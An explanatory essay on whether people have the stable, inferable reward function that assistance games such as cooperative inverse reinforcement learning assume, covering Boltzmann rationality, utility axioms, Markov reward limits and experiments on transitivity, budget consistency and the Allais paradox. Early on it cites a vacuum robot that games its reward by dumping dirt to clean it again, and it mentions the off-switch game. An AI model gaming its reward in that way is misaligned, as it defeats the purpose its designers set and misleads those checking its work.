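# Do people have a stable reward function that assistance games can infer?

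## What does an assistance game assume about the person it helps?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing at the start what the person wants. The two act in the same environment and share one payoff, the person's. The person knows what the payoff depends on, and the machine has to infer it, mainly from what the person does. Fern and colleagues published an early version in 2014. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), introduced the form that most later work builds on.

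Assistance games are meant to avoid a familiar problem in artificial intelligence. Engineers normally give a system a fixed objective and an algorithm that finds the behaviour that scores best on it, so a mistake in the objective leads to a mistake in the behaviour. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the machine isn't given the objective and starts out uncertain about it, so it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. In a later variant called the off-switch game, this uncertainty also gives it a reason to let the person turn it off.

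An assistance game assumes that the person has an objective in the form of a fixed rule that scores situations and actions. Whether real people have such a rule and whether the safety benefits depend on it are separate questions. A model can be useful for designing machines even if part of it doesn't correspond exactly to anything in the world.

### Preference, utility, reward and value

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which may show in a choice or a stated judgement. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, or every whole history, with higher numbers for better ones. A single utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they satisfy certain axioms. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and the action someone takes in it, and the value of a whole history is the sum of those numbers over time.

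In the mathematics, the "value" of a situation is the total reward expected from then on, while in everyday speech a person's "values" are what they consider important, such as honesty or looking after their parents. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not fundamental, because people construct them from their reasons and their values in this everyday sense.

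Researchers in the field use the terms "reward" and "utility" loosely. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) uses "utility" for what most of his colleagues call "reward" because R already stands for the robot.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Assistance games build on an older technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward under a given reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour, assumes that it is at least roughly the best behaviour for some reward function, and looks for that function. If a person heads for the coffee pot every morning, the program infers that coffee has a high reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this technique to make machines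 helpful. The first is that a machine that adopted the inferred function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, which is easily fixed by making its aim the person's reward. The deeper flaw is that the technique assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no machine were there to learn. Brewing a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to brew one. A person who wanted it to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate.

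CIRL therefore makes the person a player. It is a two-player Markov game, which means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and on what the players now do. Its ingredients are these:

- a set of states of the world, with s for the current one;
- two sets of actions, one for the person (a_H, for "human") and one for the machine (a_R, for "robot");
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
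- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the person's;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), whose number both players receive;
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step, the person and the machine both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The state changes during the game, but θ stays fixed.

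The machine doesn't know θ, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value. Each action by the person shifts those probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the machine can discard the rest of the history. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game with a person who knows the objective, a robot that does not, and a starting distribution that both know.

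### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper gives a simple example in which a person needs office supplies. A number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples. She values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, so she cares only about paperclips when θ = 1 and only about staples when θ = 0.

She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The machine then moves alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. It starts with every value of θ equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. At that value, 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either item is worth 45, so without further evidence the machine would make 50 of each.

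Now suppose the machine knows that she makes two staples when θ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. Her choice cuts the range of possible θ to a third of its former width. The machine's best move is then the one that scores highest at the mean of the remaining values.

| Person makes | θ must lie between | Mean of the belief | Machine makes | Expected reward |
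|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0 and 1/3 | 1/6 | 90 staples | 75 |
| 1 of each | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 |
| 2 paperclips | 2/3 and 1 | 5/6 | 90 paperclips | 75 |

The rule of thirds is only an illustration, and she can do better. A person who considered only her own two items would make two staples whenever θ was even slightly below 0.5. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a machine that assumes people choose this way will infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. The two choices are equally good when 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), match 51 of each, worth 51, which happens at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. In the best equilibrium of the game, she makes one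 of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas the short-sighted person would do so only at exactly 0.5.

So even in this tiny world, her behaviour is partly a message to the machine, and what it reveals about θ depends on how she expects the machine to interpret it.

### Boltzmann rationality

The person in the example never slips. Real people do, and the usual way to allow for it is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics: people pick better options more often, and the more an error would cost, the rarer it is. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, simplified a little, the probability that a person picks option c is

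P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of c and the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer. The parameter β stands for how reliably the person picks what is best for her. Take the office again, with θ = 0.25 and no thought of teaching. Two staples are worth 1.5, one of each 1, and two paperclips 0.5. With β = 0 she picks each a third of the time. With β = 1 the shares are about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. With β = 10 she makes two staples more than 99 times in 100.

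The machine uses the same formula backwards. It calculates how probable the observed choice would have been under each value of θ and raises or lowers that value's probability accordingly. β therefore determines how much one choice counts as evidence. If the machine sees her make two staples and assumes she is perfectly reliable, the mean of its belief falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With β = 1 the mean falls only to about 0.35, and with β = 0 it does not move. Below a β of roughly one third, the mean stays so close to 0.5 that the machine still makes 50 of each, as it would if she had done nothing.

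Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, for a person who on average gets within some fixed distance of the best reward. It also fits many kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, comparisons and someone reaching for the off switch. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.) Researchers usually treat β as one fixed noise level, but that paper proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback.

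β is difficult to choose because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that nobody can estimate β without already having some reward function to calibrate it. Guessing is also risky, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high does particular harm to what the machine infers.

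The formula has r on its right-hand side, so it describes a person who has a reward function and sometimes misses the best option. If the choices come from a person who has no reward function, the calculation still returns probabilities over Θ that add up to one. The machine cannot infer that the person has no reward function unless someone adds that possibility to the list of hypotheses.

### Four assumptions about θ

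The 2016 definition describes Θ as a set of "static reward parameters, only observed by" the person. This assumes that θ exists, that it stays the same, and that the person knows it. Inferring θ from behaviour also assumes that behaviour carries information about it. Each of these four assumptions can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each, though people often argue about them all at once as the question of whether humans are rational.

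In the office example, assuming that θ exists means assuming that the person would trade paperclips for staples at some rate. This is plausible for stationery but less so for a career and a friendship, because she may neither rank one above the other nor regard them as equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) drops the assumption of complete rankings and gives the machine a list of payoffs instead of a single number. It also argues that ordinary preference data cannot show where a person's ranking is incomplete, because the people who supply the data must always pick one of two answers. The relevant evidence is whether a person's choices are consistent enough for one function to describe them, and whether the brain values different kinds of goods on a common scale.

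A stable reward function stays the same over time and across contexts. θ could exist but differ between Monday and Friday, or between home and the office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual approach treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of the setting and the people present. Researchers can test stability by giving the same people the same options again, after a gap or in different words.

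Assistance games do not always need to assume that θ is fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that even if θ changes in every round, the person and the machine can learn to do nearly as well as a benchmark set at about 63 per cent of what the best unchanging pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. This guarantee requires the whole sequence of θs to be settled before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on what the pair can learn if an adversary can choose each new θ in response to earlier rounds. An adversary is a worst case, and milder influence may do less damage. Still, the guarantee does not cover a person whose wants shift because of what the machine does, which seems to describe many people who use a recommendation system.

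A person can also have a stable θ without knowing what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who tries different desk layouts to find out which suits her. It models her as a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. She tells the robot which machine she wants, the robot decides which one to play, and only she sees the payout. If she knew the payouts and only occasionally asked for the wrong machine, the robot could play whichever she requested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game ran. But if she is still learning and always asks for the machine that has looked best so far, the same robot can keep failing indefinitely. An unlucky early payout can put her off the better machine, so the robot keeps playing the worse one and neither of them gets the evidence that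 would correct the mistake. A robot that makes sure she tries every machine from time to time avoids this problem, provided she asks most often for the one with the best record. Whether real people discover existing tastes, as this learner does, or make up an answer when asked is a question for experiments on how preferences form.

The last assumption is about how θ relates to behaviour. A smoker may want to quit, know it, go on wanting it for years, and still light another cigarette. Hadfield-Menell argues that with unlimited data a machine can learn how its environment works, but it cannot learn the goal behind someone's behaviour without assuming how goals and behaviour are related. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. Research on systematic error provides evidence about whether it is true, and mathematical results on identifiability (whether the data could single out one reward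 function) show how much the inference depends on it.

All four assumptions can hold in a narrow task. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There θ is a plan of the finished house, one of more than 10^400 possible arrangements of blocks. The program draws the plan from a collection of houses, and it doesn't change during the session. The builder can see the plan, and nearly every block she lays is evidence of it. With real players, the assistant significantly cut the number of actions they needed. The result shows that a machine can infer a very complicated θ when one exists, but not whether a person's wider wants have that form.

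Outside such tasks, the assumptions are harder to satisfy together. On a podcast about AI risk, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Hadfield-Menell how realistic it is to assume that the person has a reward parameter, θ, and observes it at the start. Hadfield-Menell called the model "wrong but perhaps useful" and said that it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a settled account of what would really be good for the person, it may well be static, but she can hardly be said to observe it, and its link to her behaviour might be "incredibly complicated". If θ is closer to how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour look more reasonable, but θ is not static.

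## What would it take for a reward function to describe a person?

A person can have preferences without having a reward function. Mathematical results called representation theorems show that numbers of a certain kind can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences obey certain rules, or axioms. A plain ranking requires only a couple of axioms. A utility function that covers risky choices requires more, and a reward that adds up over time requires more still.

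### From a ranking to a utility function

To form a ranking, a person's preferences must satisfy two axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If both axioms hold for a list of options, we can number the options from worst to best.

Transitivity is a demanding condition. Suppose someone has to choose between every pair of dishes on a menu of ten. There are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, of which only 3.6 million are consistent with a ranking. A person who answered by tossing a coin would satisfy transitivity about once in ten million attempts.

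Completeness requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana is different from having no preference at all, as may happen with virtues like justice and mercy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. An extra ten pounds for one option would decide the matter if she were indifferent, but probably wouldn't if she can't rank the two lives.

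The numbers in a ranking show only its order. An assistance game needs more, because the machine is uncertain about θ and must weigh a chance of pleasing the person a lot against a chance of disappointing her. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that two further axioms are enough. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same odds. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B.

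Continuity puts the options on a scale. Suppose a person prefers hiking to visiting a museum, and visiting a museum to staying at home. We can give hiking a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the museum and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of hiking and a 30 per cent chance of staying at home, the museum has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 20, 17 and 10 would work as well as 1, 0.7 and 0. But the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities are the same on every such scale.

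Some reasonable-looking goals break these axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that limit an average. Suppose a woman wants the most enjoyable holiday she can have while keeping her expected spending under £1,000. A week in Wales costs £900 and a week in Rome, which she would enjoy more, costs £1,400, so she picks Wales. Now a travel agent offers her either trip on a coin toss, with a free week at home if she loses. The expected costs are £450 and £700, both under her limit, so she picks Rome, which violates independence. A parent who would accept no risk to her child, however small, for any amount of money violates continuity, because no such gamble would leave her indifferent between taking it and refusing it.

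These axioms concern what a person wants, and her behaviour can fall short of that. Bowling and colleagues make this point in answer to the objection that psychologists have shown people to be irrational. The answer is fair, but the theorem assumes that goals satisfy the axioms, and experiments on choice have to settle whether people's goals do.

### From utility to reward

A utility function can score a whole life at once, while a reward function has to score each step, and those scores have to add up to the score for the whole life.

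An easy way to turn a person's utility function into a reward function is to let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These changes add up to the total utility, so anyone who satisfies the four axioms has a reward function of this kind. But calculating today's reward may then require remembering everything that has happened. The reward in CIRL is a Markov reward, which means that it depends only on the current state and actions.

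Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Take any two ways the future might go, and put the same step in front of both. The axiom requires that this step only scales the difference in value between the two futures, by a factor that depends on the step and nothing else. In symbols,

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is the step, h is what follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It follows that nothing in the past can reverse her ranking of possible futures.

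Promises do exactly that. Suppose a woman either promises on Friday to help a friend move house or makes no promise. On Saturday she either helps or goes to the beach. If she promised, she would rather help, and if she didn't, she would rather go to the beach. The first preference requires

r(promise) + γ · r(help) > r(promise) + γ · r(beach)

The reward for promising cancels out, so r(help) must be greater than r(beach). By the same reasoning, her second preference requires r(beach) to be greater than r(help). No choice of rewards satisfies both, even though her preferences are consistent and an ordinary utility function over whole weekends can represent them.

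*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) reports the same limit when a designer uses rewards to tell a machine what to do. One example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state records only the machine's position. Another has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state, with either arrangement acceptable. For both arrangements to get the top score, the two actions must be equally good in each state, but then using the same action in both states gets the top score too. Keeping a promise has this structure, since what matters is whether the second action fits the first. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express.

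Using several rewards at once removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a list of reward numbers can pick out any chosen set of deterministic behaviours. Bowling and colleagues reply that this added expressiveness requires giving up at least one axiom, so the person no longer has a single scale of value.

A simpler remedy is to put the relevant past into the state. If the state on Saturday includes "has promised to help", then helping with a promise outstanding and helping without one are different steps and can have different rewards. This works, but someone has to know which facts about the past matter to her, and adding twenty yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by about a million. If the state contains her whole history, the fifth axiom no longer rules anything out.

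### What Boltzmann choice adds

Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption about how rewards turn into choices, brings in a further condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · (r(a) − r(b)))

In a Boltzmann model of choice, the relative probability of two options does not depend on which other options are available. In the office example with θ = 0.25 and β = 1, the person makes two staples about 1.65 times as often as one staple and one paperclip, whether or not she could also make two paperclips.

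The psychologist Duncan Luce built his 1959 theory of choice on this condition. Economists use the same rule under the name multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, and *Debreu's choice model* gives the now standard version of his objection. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. She would presumably still drive half the time and split her bus trips between the two colours. But Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, so it predicts that she will drive only a third of the time.

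Besides forecasting badly, the formula misleads a machine that infers rewards. If the machine sees her drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, the formula implies that the car is worth about 0.69/β more to her than the blue bus. Before the red bus arrived, it implied that the two were worth the same to her, though neither her tastes, the car, nor the blue bus has changed since.

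She may still have a utility function in this example. Perhaps she feels like driving only on some mornings, and her mood affects both buses alike. Random-utility models, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as an alternative to the Boltzmann rule, can describe this by adding random variation to the utilities and assuming she picks the option with the highest result. So a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives may be evidence only against the choice rule. A case where adding a new option made her choose an old one more often would be harder to explain, because mood shifts of this kind couldn't produce it.

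### The triviality problem

All these conditions might suggest that a person could easily fail to have a utility function. In one sense, though, nobody can fail.

Any rule of behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) by defining a utility function over whole histories that gives 1 point each time the agent does what the rule prescribes and 0 points otherwise. An agent that follows the rule collects every available point, so it maximises the function perfectly. Shah was arguing against the idea that a highly intelligent machine must pursue goals because it must maximise some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, disputes his conclusion but illustrates the construction with a creature that only twitches,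 and so perfectly maximises a function that rewards twitching.

This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out patterns of choice only if the same option can come up more than once. The ten dishes provided a test because curry counted as the same option every time, but whole histories never repeat. Suppose a man swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, paying a penny each time. He ends up with an apple again and has lost threepence. But if the options are histories, he may have preferred the one with the three trades to the one where he just kept his apple. Shah adds that in a world without chance, the axioms about gambles don't apply, so only transitivity remains, and it is trivial to satisfy by ranking whatever the agent chose above whatever it didn't.

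The same problem arises with Markov rewards. If a person's behaviour depends only on the state, a reward of 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for any other action makes her behaviour optimal.

A function of this sort gives a machine nothing to generalise from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits the purchases values apples more than oranges. Another gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but only the first helps a machine choose what to buy for her next week. To extend the second, the machine would already have to know what she was going to buy. A function of the second kind also can't count any of her choices as a mistake. It would give the highest value to every cigarette smoked by the smoker who wants to quit, so a machine that adopted it as her θ would help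 her smoke.

### A claim worth testing

If a reward function may depend on almost anything, it can fit any behaviour, so we need to restrict what it may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, for example, attaches value only to the state of the world at some final time. That rules out a lot of behaviour, but a restriction this tight also excludes some ordinary values, such as caring about having kept a promise, unless the final state records that the promise was kept.

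A more flexible restriction is to require the function to be compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that reward and utility functions are useful in practice largely because engineers design them to be compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the universe would be enormous and give little or no guidance in a new situation. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses a similar idea to measure coherence, treating behaviour as coherent if it is the best behaviour for some simple reward function. It considers two ways of generating behaviour at random. One picks the behaviour directly, and the other picks a reward function, with simple ones more likely, and then takes the best behaviour for it. Behaviour that is far more likely under the second method is probably the best behaviour for a simple reward function.

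We could test whether a reward function describes a person by asking her to choose between pairs of lunches. A hundred lunches make 4,950 pairs. If a machine fitted three weights, for price, spiciness and distance from the office, to only fifty of her choices and then correctly predicted nearly all the others, we would have learned something real about her. If it needed a new weight for every few choices, it would just be storing her answers.

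The weights would also have to stay the same across contexts, such as different wordings of the menu or different company at the table. A researcher can add the context to the function as a variable, but each addition makes the function more like a list of everything the person does. Functions fitted in separate settings also may not combine into one. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

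The claim to test is that a compact function, the same across contexts, predicts a person's new choices and distinguishes her errors from her wishes. Accurate prediction can't establish that the function identifies her errors correctly. A function that gives cigarettes a high reward may predict a smoker's behaviour as well as one that rewards quitting, combined with a model of how craving interferes. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption or another kind of evidence.

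It also matters whether θ is meant to generate a person's preferences or merely represent them, a distinction Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw between kinds of utility function. On the realist reading, θ is something in the person's head, perhaps a biological signal or a quantity of pleasure, and her preferences result from comparing amounts of it. On the as-if reading, θ summarises a pattern in her choices, and nothing in her brain has to correspond to it.

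A reward function that fits a person's behaviour may stop fitting when circumstances change. Suppose two commuters take the quickest route to work every day. One compares travel times each morning, and the other copied the route from a colleague years ago. A function that penalises each minute of travel describes both equally well. If a faster road opens, the function will probably still describe the first commuter, but the second may keep to his old route, and a machine that relied on the function would then predict his choice incorrectly.

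CIRL is most naturally read as a realist model, since it defines the person as observing θ and acting on it. The machine's calculations need only the as-if reading, because they use only the probability of each action under each θ. But on the as-if reading, an error can only mean departing from the person's usual pattern, so a mistake she makes every day becomes part of θ. On the realist reading, θ is a cause in her head, so a smoker's wish to quit can be part of it no matter how regularly she smokes. Repeated choices are enough to test whether the as-if reading holds for someone, but testing the realist reading also requires evidence about how her brain arrives at those choices.

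## How consistent are people's choices?

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have asked the same people many related questions in the same format, mostly choices between small gambles. They then check whether a single ranking or utility function could have produced all of a person's answers.

### Circular choices

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence against transitivity in 1969. He used five gambles, ordered so that each had a slightly smaller prize than the one before but a higher chance of winning.

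In 2007 dollars, the first of five gambles, a, offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $28.00, and the last, e, offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by one chance in 24, which is easy to ignore, so someone might choose the bigger prize each time, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The chances of winning a and e differ by four in 24, so the same person might choose e over a, and no utility function can represent that circle of preferences.

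Tversky showed eight students each of the ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so he counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, some students had circular preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when their preferences on each occasion do not. Their example is an academic adviser who meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking changes. On Monday it is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesday it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Friday it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term she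 picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, although she always chooses the closer place.

They therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings, with some ranking in force at every moment but not always the same one. For any three options x, y and z, this requires

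P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who picks x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent of the time and x over z only 70 per cent of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds 1. His majority choices still give a consistent ranking, with x first, y second and z third.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain. Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates, they added a set of gambles with equal average winnings and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of data, two broke the inequalities significantly, both from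 the same student. The test is fairly demanding, because none of 1,000 sets simulated from other patterns of choice satisfied every inequality outright, while at least 23 of the students' 54 sets did.

*Risky decision making* reports that other attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern have also failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported him. They propose a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, which produces circular preferences in some people but not in others.

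This is only partly good news for assistance games. It suggests that people rarely have circular preferences at any one moment, but the mixture model lets their ranking change from one question to the next. In the adviser's case, we can restore a fixed θ by including her classroom in the state, because a constant dislike of walking explains everything she does. When a student wavers between two gambles, nobody knows what we could add to the state to restore a fixed θ, or whether anything would work.

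### Choices on a budget

A stricter test requires one ranking to fit all of a person's choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran this test with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at prices that changed each time. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, each equally likely, and paid the participant €0.25 for each point in that account.

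Suppose a woman has a budget of 100 in round 1, when a point in account X costs 1 and a point in account Y costs 2. She puts 20 points in X and 40 in Y. In round 2 the prices are swapped, and she puts 40 points in X and 20 in Y. Her second choice would have cost only 80 in round 1, so rejecting it then implies that she prefers her first choice. But her first choice would also have cost only 80 in round 2, so rejecting it then implies the opposite. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

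The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a score for how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which we can shrink all the budgets without leaving a contradiction. In symbols, we count a choice x as evidence that she likes x at least as much as z only if

e · (p · x) ≥ p · z

where p stands for the prices she faced when she chose x, and e is between 0 and 1. Afriat's index is the highest e at which the remaining evidence is consistent. In the example it is 0.8, because on a budget of 80 she could only just have afforded the rejected option in either round, so her choices no longer show a strict preference in both directions. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every choice.

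The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. About 23 per cent of them never contradicted themselves, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged about 0.66. Participants in an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, mostly students, averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about five percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored about three points lower than people on high incomes.

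*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) questions whether a score of 0.88 means that 12 per cent of income was wasted. It also shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still score as more rational. The score may also miss how severe a conflict is, as a small change to the example shows. If the woman had chosen 45 and 10 in round 2, that option would have cost her 65 in round 1 instead of 80, so the conflict would look worse. But the index would still be 0.8, because removing the weaker of the two conflicting preferences is enough to resolve the contradiction.

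A high score can also come from a rule that has little to do with what someone wants. A participant who puts every point in X scores a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the scores. (Rounds 1 and 2 in the example are mirror images, which is why favouring the more expensive account produced a contradiction.) The average score fell to 0.733. They also acknowledge that people may handle a hard problem by following a simple rule, and that the ranking implied by the rule may not be their true one. A machine that observed only the choices would mistake the rule for θ.

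Still, the scores seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those whose finances were managed by someone who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. But consistency may not be one general trait. For the 624 participants who had also taken part in a separate experiment on risk, Afriat's index had a correlation of only 0.18 with an estimate of how rarely they chose at random in that experiment.

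These results are compatible with the ones on transitivity, because someone whose ranking changes from question to question, as the adviser's does, can pass the mixture test and fail this one. Choi and colleagues mention such changes as one possible cause of low scores, along with slips of the hand and rules of thumb.

### The Allais paradox

Both tests so far concern the existence of a ranking. An assistance game also needs the numbers to work for gambles, which brings in the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two questions to challenge it. One offers a choice between

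- A: 100 million francs for certain;
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The other offers a choice between

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing;
- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Give nothing a utility of 0, and write u(100) and u(500) for the utilities of the two prizes. Choosing A over B requires

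u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500). But choosing D over C requires 0.10 · u(500) > 0.11 · u(100). No pair of utilities satisfies both inequalities, and none is consistent with the opposite pattern of choosing B and C.

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalyzed data from 81 experiments and concluded that the A and D pattern is fragile. Economists had treated it as robust for decades and built new theories of choice to accommodate it. The pattern appears mainly when the prizes are very large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each option as a plain list of probabilities.

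Experiments by the economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, show how much the size of the prizes matters. The top prize was either several million dollars or about $28. The figures are percentages of participants.

| Participants and prizes | Number | Fits expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 15.5 |
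| Dutch public, small imaginary sums | 501 | 78.8 | 15.4 | 5.8 |
| Dutch public, small real sums | 524 | 74.4 | 18.5 | 7.1 |
| Students, imaginary millions | 70 | 64.3 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| Students, small imaginary sums | 79 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Students, small real sums | 74 | 91.9 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

More than nine in ten students gave answers that fit some expected-utility function when the sums were small, but only half of the Dutch public did when the sums were hypothetical millions. We would expect half to do so if everyone answered by tossing a coin.

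Neither random guessing nor Boltzmann rationality can explain their answers, though. The difference in expected utility between A and B is 0.11 · u(100) − 0.10 · u(500), the same as between C and D. A Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed β therefore picks A over B and C over D with the same probability, p. If her two choices are independent, she has a p(1 − p) chance of choosing A and D, and the same chance of choosing B and C. So the two patterns that expected utility theory rules out should be equally common if they come from random errors, however much people differ in their utilities or their reliability. But members of the Dutch public chose A and D more than twice as often as B and C in all three experiments.

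The imbalance can also go the other way. To get from A to B, Allais took 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize and gave ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the probability about evenly instead, choosing B and C tends to be more common. In four experiments of this kind, between 39 and 56 per cent of participants chose B and C, and no more than 6.4 per cent chose A and D. The departures are systematic, but they aren't one fixed bias that a machine could subtract.

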